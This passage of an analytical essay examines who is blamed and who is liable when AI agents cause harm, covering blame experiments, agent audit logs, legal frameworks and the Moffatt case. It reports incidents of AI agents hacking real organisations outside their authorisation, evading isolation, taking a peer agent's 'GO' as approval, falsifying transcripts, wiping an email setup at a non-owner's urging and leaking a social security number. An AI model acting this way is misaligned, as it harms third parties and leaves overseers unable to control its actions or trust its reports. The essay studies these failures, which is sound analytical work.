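Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied mistakes that nobody could trace to one member of a team. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a bank worker who processed loans with either another worker or an AI system. An audit then found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more responsibility for the human worker the question was about.

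In the second study, participants assigned the worker about 65 points of responsibility for falsifying clients' financial information when the worker was paired with an AI, and 51 when the worker was paired with a colleague. For a filing error, the figures were 65 and 54. These are medium to large effects (0.71 and 0.60). The other studies found differences of 7 to 10 points, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.52. People also assigned more responsibility to themselves when they imagined that their partner was an AI.

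Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see the AI as less autonomous. The AI works within limits that others have set, so the human seems to be the one who could have decided otherwise. In the second study, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of difference. Ratings of how much the AI had a mind and how threatened the workers felt did not account for the effect in the studies that tested them.

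The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have described the human as more autonomous to justify an answer they had already given. The researchers also did not register their predictions and analyses in advance. Researchers could test the explanation directly by telling some participants that the AI had wide authority and others that it had very little, then checking whether the two groups assigned responsibility differently.

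### Do the scenarios explain the conflict?

In Carro and Lagnado's basic story, people blame the AI more, while in the other two sets of experiments they mostly blame the human more. Much of this difference is explained by who had done something wrong in each story. Carro and Lagnado's user had asked for something innocent and the AI had chosen a crime, so participants blamed the AI. Awad and colleagues also found that people blamed the machine when only the machine had made a mistake. When both the person and the machine were at fault, or nobody knew which was, people leaned towards blaming the person.

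This pattern probably doesn't explain every result. Carro and Lagnado cite two other studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, and one in healthcare that found little difference. The methods also vary in ways that affect the results. On Nyilasy and colleagues' slider, any responsibility taken from the AI had to go to the human. Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale for each party, so participants could blame everyone heavily or nobody.

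The PocketOS deletion resembles the version in which the user asks for something harmless and the AI chooses the means. We would then expect people to blame the agent more than the user, and the headlines about a "rogue" agent fit this. The coverage barely mentioned the user who set the task, though that user was the person closest to the deletion. Critics who blamed a person mostly blamed Crane, for leaving a production key where the agent could find it. He could have decided differently, so he only weakly fits the idea of a crumple zone, a person blamed for something they had little control over.

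### Delegating and honesty

Who people expect to be blamed may also affect what they ask a machine to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine do it.

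About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a three. Other participants only set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, so they could favour profit without telling the machine to lie. Between 12 and 16 per cent of them chose full honesty.

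The researchers also gave dishonest instructions to human agents and AI models. The people often refused to cheat for someone else, even when refusing cost them money, while the models usually complied. Developers have since replaced those models, so the compliance rates may be out of date. The finding about vague goals is more likely to last because it concerns how people behave.

These experiments measured cheating, not blame, but they fit well with Carro and Lagnado's results. Observers gave the user 87 points of blame for ordering a crime and 50 for asking for money and leaving the method to the AI. Someone who wants the profit with less blame therefore has a reason to keep the instructions vague. Observers might blame the user more if they knew that the user had expected the machine to cheat, which Carro and Lagnado's story did not suggest.

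### Explaining someone else's decision

For many workers, the problem is closer to the one Elish described. A bank clerk may have to tell a customer that software has refused a loan, even though the clerk did not make the decision and cannot change it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers who have to explain AI decisions that they did not make. These workers are accountable for decisions they are not responsible for, and an angry customer may not distinguish between the two.

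Interviews are a good way to learn what this position is like for the people in it. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common it is, and workers' accounts of being blamed are indirect evidence of whom customers blame. To find out whether AI makes things worse, one would also need to interview workers who explain decisions made by human colleagues, since clerks were apologising for head office's decisions long before software was involved.

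### Blaming the right person

These results describe whom people blame, not whom they should blame, and both the two thousand Americans judging a crash and the jury judging a carmaker could be wrong. To judge whether Vasquez or McGee deserved the blame they received, we have to ask what they and the people who designed their cars controlled and knew.

The experiments can reveal a bias only if we assume how much blame each party deserved. Awad and colleagues worry that people react too weakly to a machine's mistakes. But if a car cannot deserve blame, people are right to blame it less than its driver, and their mistake is to blame its maker less too. In Nyilasy and colleagues' story, there was no reason to blame one human colleague more than the other, so an even split made sense. An even split is less clearly right when the partner is an AI, because the human might reasonably have had a duty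 to check its work. The bank might also deserve more blame than either of them, but participants could not assign it any on the slider.

Better evidence could settle whom people actually blame. Researchers could take every serious accident that a national safety board investigated over several years, rather than choosing the striking ones, and record whom the press blamed in the first week and again after the final report. If Elish is right, the press should blame the operator at first and shift towards designers and managers as the facts come out, perhaps too late to help the operator. The researchers should also record whom employers dismissed, whom prosecutors charged and who paid, since these outcomes matter more to the people involved than a blame rating out of 100.

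Mock juries would help show how a machine's involvement affects blame. Jurors could hear full evidence and deliberate about the same mistake, made by a human colleague in some trials and by an AI in others, and then rate the blame of the operator, the manufacturer and the employer separately. If blame shifts from people and companies to the machine, their total should be lower in the trials with an AI. If blame shifts to the nearest person, the operator's rating should be higher in those trials, even though the operator had no more control. Both could happen at once if the operator's rating rose but the companies' ratings fell by more.

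## Working out who acted when AI agents pass tasks along

A crash or a wrongly refused loan usually involves one or two people and one machine, but AI agents can hand parts of a task to other agents, which use tools and services that other companies run. After an accident, it may be unclear which of them did the damage, or on whose behalf. If missing records are the only problem, engineers can fix it by keeping better ones. But Suchman and Weber argue that more than one boundary between person and machine can fit the same facts. If they are right, people could know every step and still disagree about who acted.

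### Ten payments and a log

A delegation chain is the sequence of people, agents and tools a task passes through before something happens. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agent A handing a task to agent B, which uses third-party software to fetch sensitive data. The log records B's request but not that A started the task, so B appears to have acted alone.

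They propose two measures of how well a log preserves such chains. *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain, from whatever carried out the action back to whoever started the task. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of parties the auditor can recover by working back from the action to the first gap.

Suppose a manager asks agent A to clear a backlog of refunds. Agent A delegates the payments to agent B, which makes ten of them with a payment tool. The true chain behind each payment has four parties: the tool, agent B, agent A and the manager.

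| Payments | Parties the log identifies | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | Tool, agent B, agent A, manager | 4 |
| 7 and 8 | Tool, agent B | 2 |
| 9 | Tool, agent B, manager | 2 |
| 10 | Tool | 1 |

The log has the whole chain for six of the ten payments, so attribution completeness is 0.6. The average depth is (6 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 1) ÷ 10, or 3.1 out of a maximum of 4. Payment 9 has a depth of only 2, even though the manager appears in the log, because agent A is missing and nothing else connects the manager to agent B.

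Neither figure would help someone investigating payment 10. Calculating them also requires knowing the true chains. Engineers know these in a test they have set up, but after a real accident the true chain is what the investigator is trying to find.

Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each action before an agent carries it out and then writes a signed record, linked to the previous one so that later changes are detectable. This added little delay, a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, but the program recorded only the immediate actor and the session, not the full chain of delegation behind them. Nian and colleagues list recording the whole chain as an unsolved problem, partly because the agents may run on different companies' software and each company may hold only part of the record.

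If the logs are gone, an auditor may still be able to work out which agent wrote which text from the text itself. In tests with four to six agents, researchers used hidden statistical signals in the text to assign 82 to 87 per cent of it to the right agent. With all identifying information removed, agent-level accuracy was only 22 to 24 per cent. The same research group built all these tools and has not yet tried a complete audit of a working system.

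### Identifiers and signed permission

Another approach is to make agents identify themselves before they act. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry ID naming its owner. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative that covers agents' identity and authorisation.

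An identifier shows whose agent it is, but not what the owner has allowed it to do. Tobin South and colleagues proposed *authenticated delegation* in 2025 to deal with this. The agent carries a signed digital token that records who authorised the agent and for what, in a form other software can check. A service can then refuse any request that goes beyond what the owner allowed.

Nian and colleagues object that such tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, not what the agent does afterwards. An agent with a token to send email on a manager's behalf might send a customer's medical history to the wrong person. The token would show that the manager had authorised emails, but not whether the manager, the agent or whoever wrote the agent's instructions had chosen what to send.

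### An agent with two people to please

*Agents of Chaos* shows what can happen when several people give an agent instructions. The researchers ran six agents for two weeks and gave each one an email account, a chat channel and the ability to run commands on its own virtual machine. Every agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could talk to it too. Twenty AI researchers took part and were encouraged to try to break the agents.

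One researcher, Natalie, asked an agent called Ash to keep secret a made-up password she had sent by email. Ash belonged to another researcher, Chris. When Ash revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, Natalie told it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When she kept pressing, it raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, Ash asked her to confirm, and she approved again.

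Ash then wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server, where Chris could see it. The reset had only cut Ash off from its mail. Chris complained about the damage and had to reinstall the software by hand.

The researchers published the full conversation, so we know the steps. But we could as naturally say that Natalie wiped the email setup through Ash as that Ash wiped it. Natalie approved the reset, but Ash had suggested it, and she had no authority over Ash, which was Chris's agent. Chris had that authority but didn't know about the request. He had also given Ash the power to wipe its email but no way to delete a single message.

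Attribution completeness would not settle this, because it depends on each chain leading back to one person who started the task. Natalie started the task here, but Ash's power to carry it out came from Chris. An auditor would have to decide which of them counts as the start of the chain before scoring the log.

In another case, a non-owner asked an agent called Jarvis directly for a social security number contained in an email. Jarvis refused, but then supplied the whole email, including the number. The researchers leave open whether responsibility lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards.

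In these cases, it is harder to work out who acted than who is to blame. If a stranger tricked a company's agent into leaking a customer's bank details, the stranger would be to blame, and so would the company if it had let the agent take orders from strangers. The study shows that such failures can happen, but it was not meant to measure how often they do.

### The same transcripts, read twice

AI developers test how well their models can break into computer systems, often by having a model find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models instead broke into the systems of real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and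 Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

Anthropic had the transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. It first interpreted the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning the main fault lay in the test and how people ran it. The models had mostly described what they found as part of a simulation, and Anthropic took them at their word.

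By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the same three incidents. It now attributed them partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also admitted that what Claude had written was not enough to support such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The new interpretation came from experiments as well as closer reading. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Investigators edited the evidence the model saw and restarted it from various points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains little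 of its behavior.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When investigators added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A clearer prompt might have prevented this incident but is less likely to have prevented the one involving Mythos 5.

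Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model took unauthorised actions there too, so the accidental connection can't be the whole explanation.

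In July, Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". By saying "as if", Anthropic committed to dealing with the problem while allowing that Irregular and the models had contributed to it. A company can accept responsibility like this before anyone has worked out how much each party contributed.

### A break-in by hundreds of agents

Anthropic had reviewed its tests because of a larger incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been running the agents on a difficult security test and had intended them to work separately and without open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents got around both restrictions and took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

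METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on. Of 30 agents that METR's team picked at random, nine had received work that came directly or indirectly from this coordinator.

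OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. An auditor would find an approval in the expected place in the log, but the agent that gave it had no authority to do so. Other agents saw the same board and refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Attributing the action to "the model" is therefore too simple, even when most of the agents are copies of one model.

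People at OpenAI had set the conditions for this. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had not applied its usual monitoring to the test, and later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also says in its technical report that on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff linked suspicious activity to an earlier run of the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

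The two companies' accounts divide the causes roughly as follows:

| Account | The model | The test set-up | The company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July | Mostly a mistaken belief that real targets were simulated | Open internet access; prompts that denied it and set no limits on where to look | Too little checking and monitoring, by Anthropic and Irregular |
| Anthropic, September | Biased reasoning and recklessness | The same | Testing before release that had not revealed how serious the problem was |
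| OpenAI, August | Cheating, extreme persistence, unauthorised communication, adopting other agents' goals | Tasks that may have been impossible; flaws in a service the agents shared | Missing safeguards; early warnings that staff did not act on |

The first and last columns overlap because each company had also trained the models. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had reinforced a kind of cheating that may have contributed to the break-in. A developer that blames its own model is therefore largely describing its own product. The distinction between the columns matters more for a company like PocketOS, which had no part in training the model it used.

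Better records would have helped at OpenAI. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR's team evaluated contained passages the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. Anthropic's incidents are better evidence that records are not enough, because its investigators knew what the models had done but at first misjudged why. Further experiments improved their explanation, so part of the difficulty was a lack of information about the models themselves rather than the steps they took.

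Even a perfect explanation of the break-in would leave a choice about how to describe it. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the models "went rogue", which makes them the actors. It also quotes a statement from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that begins "We had a significant security incident", which makes the break-in something that happened to OpenAI. One could also say that OpenAI hacked Hugging Face by accident. All three descriptions fit the same events, so no one could tell from a log which is right.

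### Paying for harm without deciding who acted

Courts often order compensation without deciding who acted. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist at work, her employer generally has to pay, however careful it was in hiring and training her. A court has to find that the driver was careless and was doing her job, but it does not have to decide whether she or the company hit the cyclist. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, similarly binds a company to a deal that its representative appeared to have the authority to make.

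Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues for extending agency law to AI agents one case at a time, because nobody can foresee every complication and write a complete set of rules in advance. One obstacle is that an employer is usually liable for a wrong an employee commits, and an AI agent may be unable to commit one. *Law-Following AI* points out that laws are directed at human beings, so an animal can act but cannot break the law.

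In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) address part of this problem by recommending objective standards of liability. A court could then ask whether the conduct was reasonable without having to find out what the agent intended. They warn that if liability depends on intention, people who use AI might escape it, because current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do.

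This works better for compensating victims than for prosecuting crimes. Zweifel-Keegan suggests that criminal hacking laws may cover less of what companies' agents do than consumer-protection law does. If the crime requires a person to have intended a break-in, and nobody at OpenAI intended the one at Hugging Face, prosecutors would need another basis for a charge.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that the legal rule depend on how the person and the agent worked together. If the person used the agent purely as a tool, ordinary law on defective products and warnings would apply. If the person and the agent planned the harmful action together, courts could draw on the rules for people who act in concert. Yao treats cases where the agent drifts away from what the person wanted as a separate type, and PocketOS seems to be one of these. A court would need a good record of the conversation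 to tell the types apart.

### Moffatt and the airline's chatbot

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for what its AI told a customer concerned a small claim against Air Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the airline did not give such reductions after travel. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

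In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected that argument. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was less reliable than another.

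The tribunal decided the case on ordinary negligence, finding that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It did not need a theory of machine agency. The ruling is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts. The case was also easy, because a single company presented the chatbot to its customers as its own.

### The FTC chairman and the "rogue" agent

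Andrew Ferguson of the FTC takes a similar view of AI agents. According to Brinsa's detailed account, he told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He wanted to use the FTC's existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. In *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, Bolt (2026) summarises his position as placing accountability on the human operators. By early October the FTC was planning to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

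Ferguson said other supposedly runaway systems had been following their instructions. The Hugging Face agents were doing so in one sense, since OpenAI had told them to solve a security test and they were trying to get a passing score on it. But OpenAI had not told them to attack another company. Ferguson's remarks make more sense as a rule about who must answer for an agent than as an account of what the agent did.

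The rule also has to specify which humans are the operators. Brinsa imagines an employee who asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the software's developer has set it to send replies without confirmation. The agent sends the customer private information. The employee's request was harmless, and the disclosure required both the employer's choice and the developer's. A regulator who holds humans accountable would still have to choose between these two companies.

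### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) traces the idea to medieval England, where people considered most domestic dogs safe, regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and killed wolves.

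| Class | Danger | Responsible owner | Example | Who is liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot | The owner |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A hospital system that prioritises emergency patients | The owner, under closer regulation |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers have modified | Often nobody, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless |
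| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet, with no clear owner | Possibly nobody under existing law |

The proposal is useful because danger and ownership call for different measures. A hospital system needs stricter testing than a chatbot, although it is clear whom to sue in both cases. Someone harmed by a wolf may have a strong claim but no one to bring it against. Weinstock expects wolves to appear when tasks pass through thousands of layers of agents and nobody can connect the last agent to a person.

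"No owner" could mean that nobody controls the agent or that nobody knows who launched it. If someone launched it but the records are lost, identifiers and better logs would help. Weinstock recognises a related case, an agent that keeps running long after its task has ended.

Under the proposal's own test, the agents in the Hugging Face incident were escaped pit bulls, although Farrar's article presents the incident as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI built the agents, ran them on its own infrastructure and announced its involvement. It remained their owner even though it lost control of them for several days.

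The law could require AI agents without an owner to have one. Arbel (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that humans own but AI systems run. The company would hold the computing power and other resources its AI systems need, so a victim would have something to claim against, and the systems would have a reason to avoid liability. Weinstock also suggests considering incorporation for AI. Either arrangement would protect victims only if the company had enough money to pay them and agents could not easily operate outside it.

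### Strict liability

If several companies contributed to a harm, strict product liability seems to simplify the victim's claim, because someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove fault.

In the United States this is less of a shortcut than it sounds. Hyperdimensional explains that since 1998 the American Law Institute's influential guidance to judges has treated design defects differently from manufacturing defects. Courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to asking whether the maker was negligent. A bottle that explodes because of a crack has a manufacturing defect, since the other bottles are fine. All copies of an AI model are normally identical, so a harmful action will usually raise a question about design. The victim may then have to show that the developer could reasonably have made the model safer.

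Lawmakers could go further and make developers pay for any harm their agents do, even when the agent is not defective, much as the common law treats someone who keeps a tiger. The most serious objection is that a company may have to pay for harm it could not have prevented, which may discourage it from selling something useful. Suppose an agent that does small firms' bookkeeping saves them 100 million dollars a year, causes 10 million dollars of damage and earns its developer 5 million. If the developer has to pay for all the damage, it will withdraw the agent or raise its price, although the agent does far more good than harm. The firms would also have less reason to keep their passwords away from the agent. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson similarly warned in his 2024 dissent that penalising the developer of a general-purpose tool for other people's misuse could chill innovation.

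The law can meet part of this objection. A court can reduce a careless firm's compensation, and a developer that has paid a victim can try to recover some of the money from other companies that contributed to the harm. The developer could also raise the price enough to cover the damage, and most of the firms would still gain from using the agent. But some firms would drop out, including careful ones that were unlikely to cause damage, unless the developer could identify the careful firms and charge them less.

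Recovering money from other companies also means arguing in court again about who did what. But by then the victim has been paid, and the dispute is between companies that hold the logs and can afford lawyers. This is better than expecting a car rental customer to work out whether Railway, Anysphere or PocketOS lost their booking.
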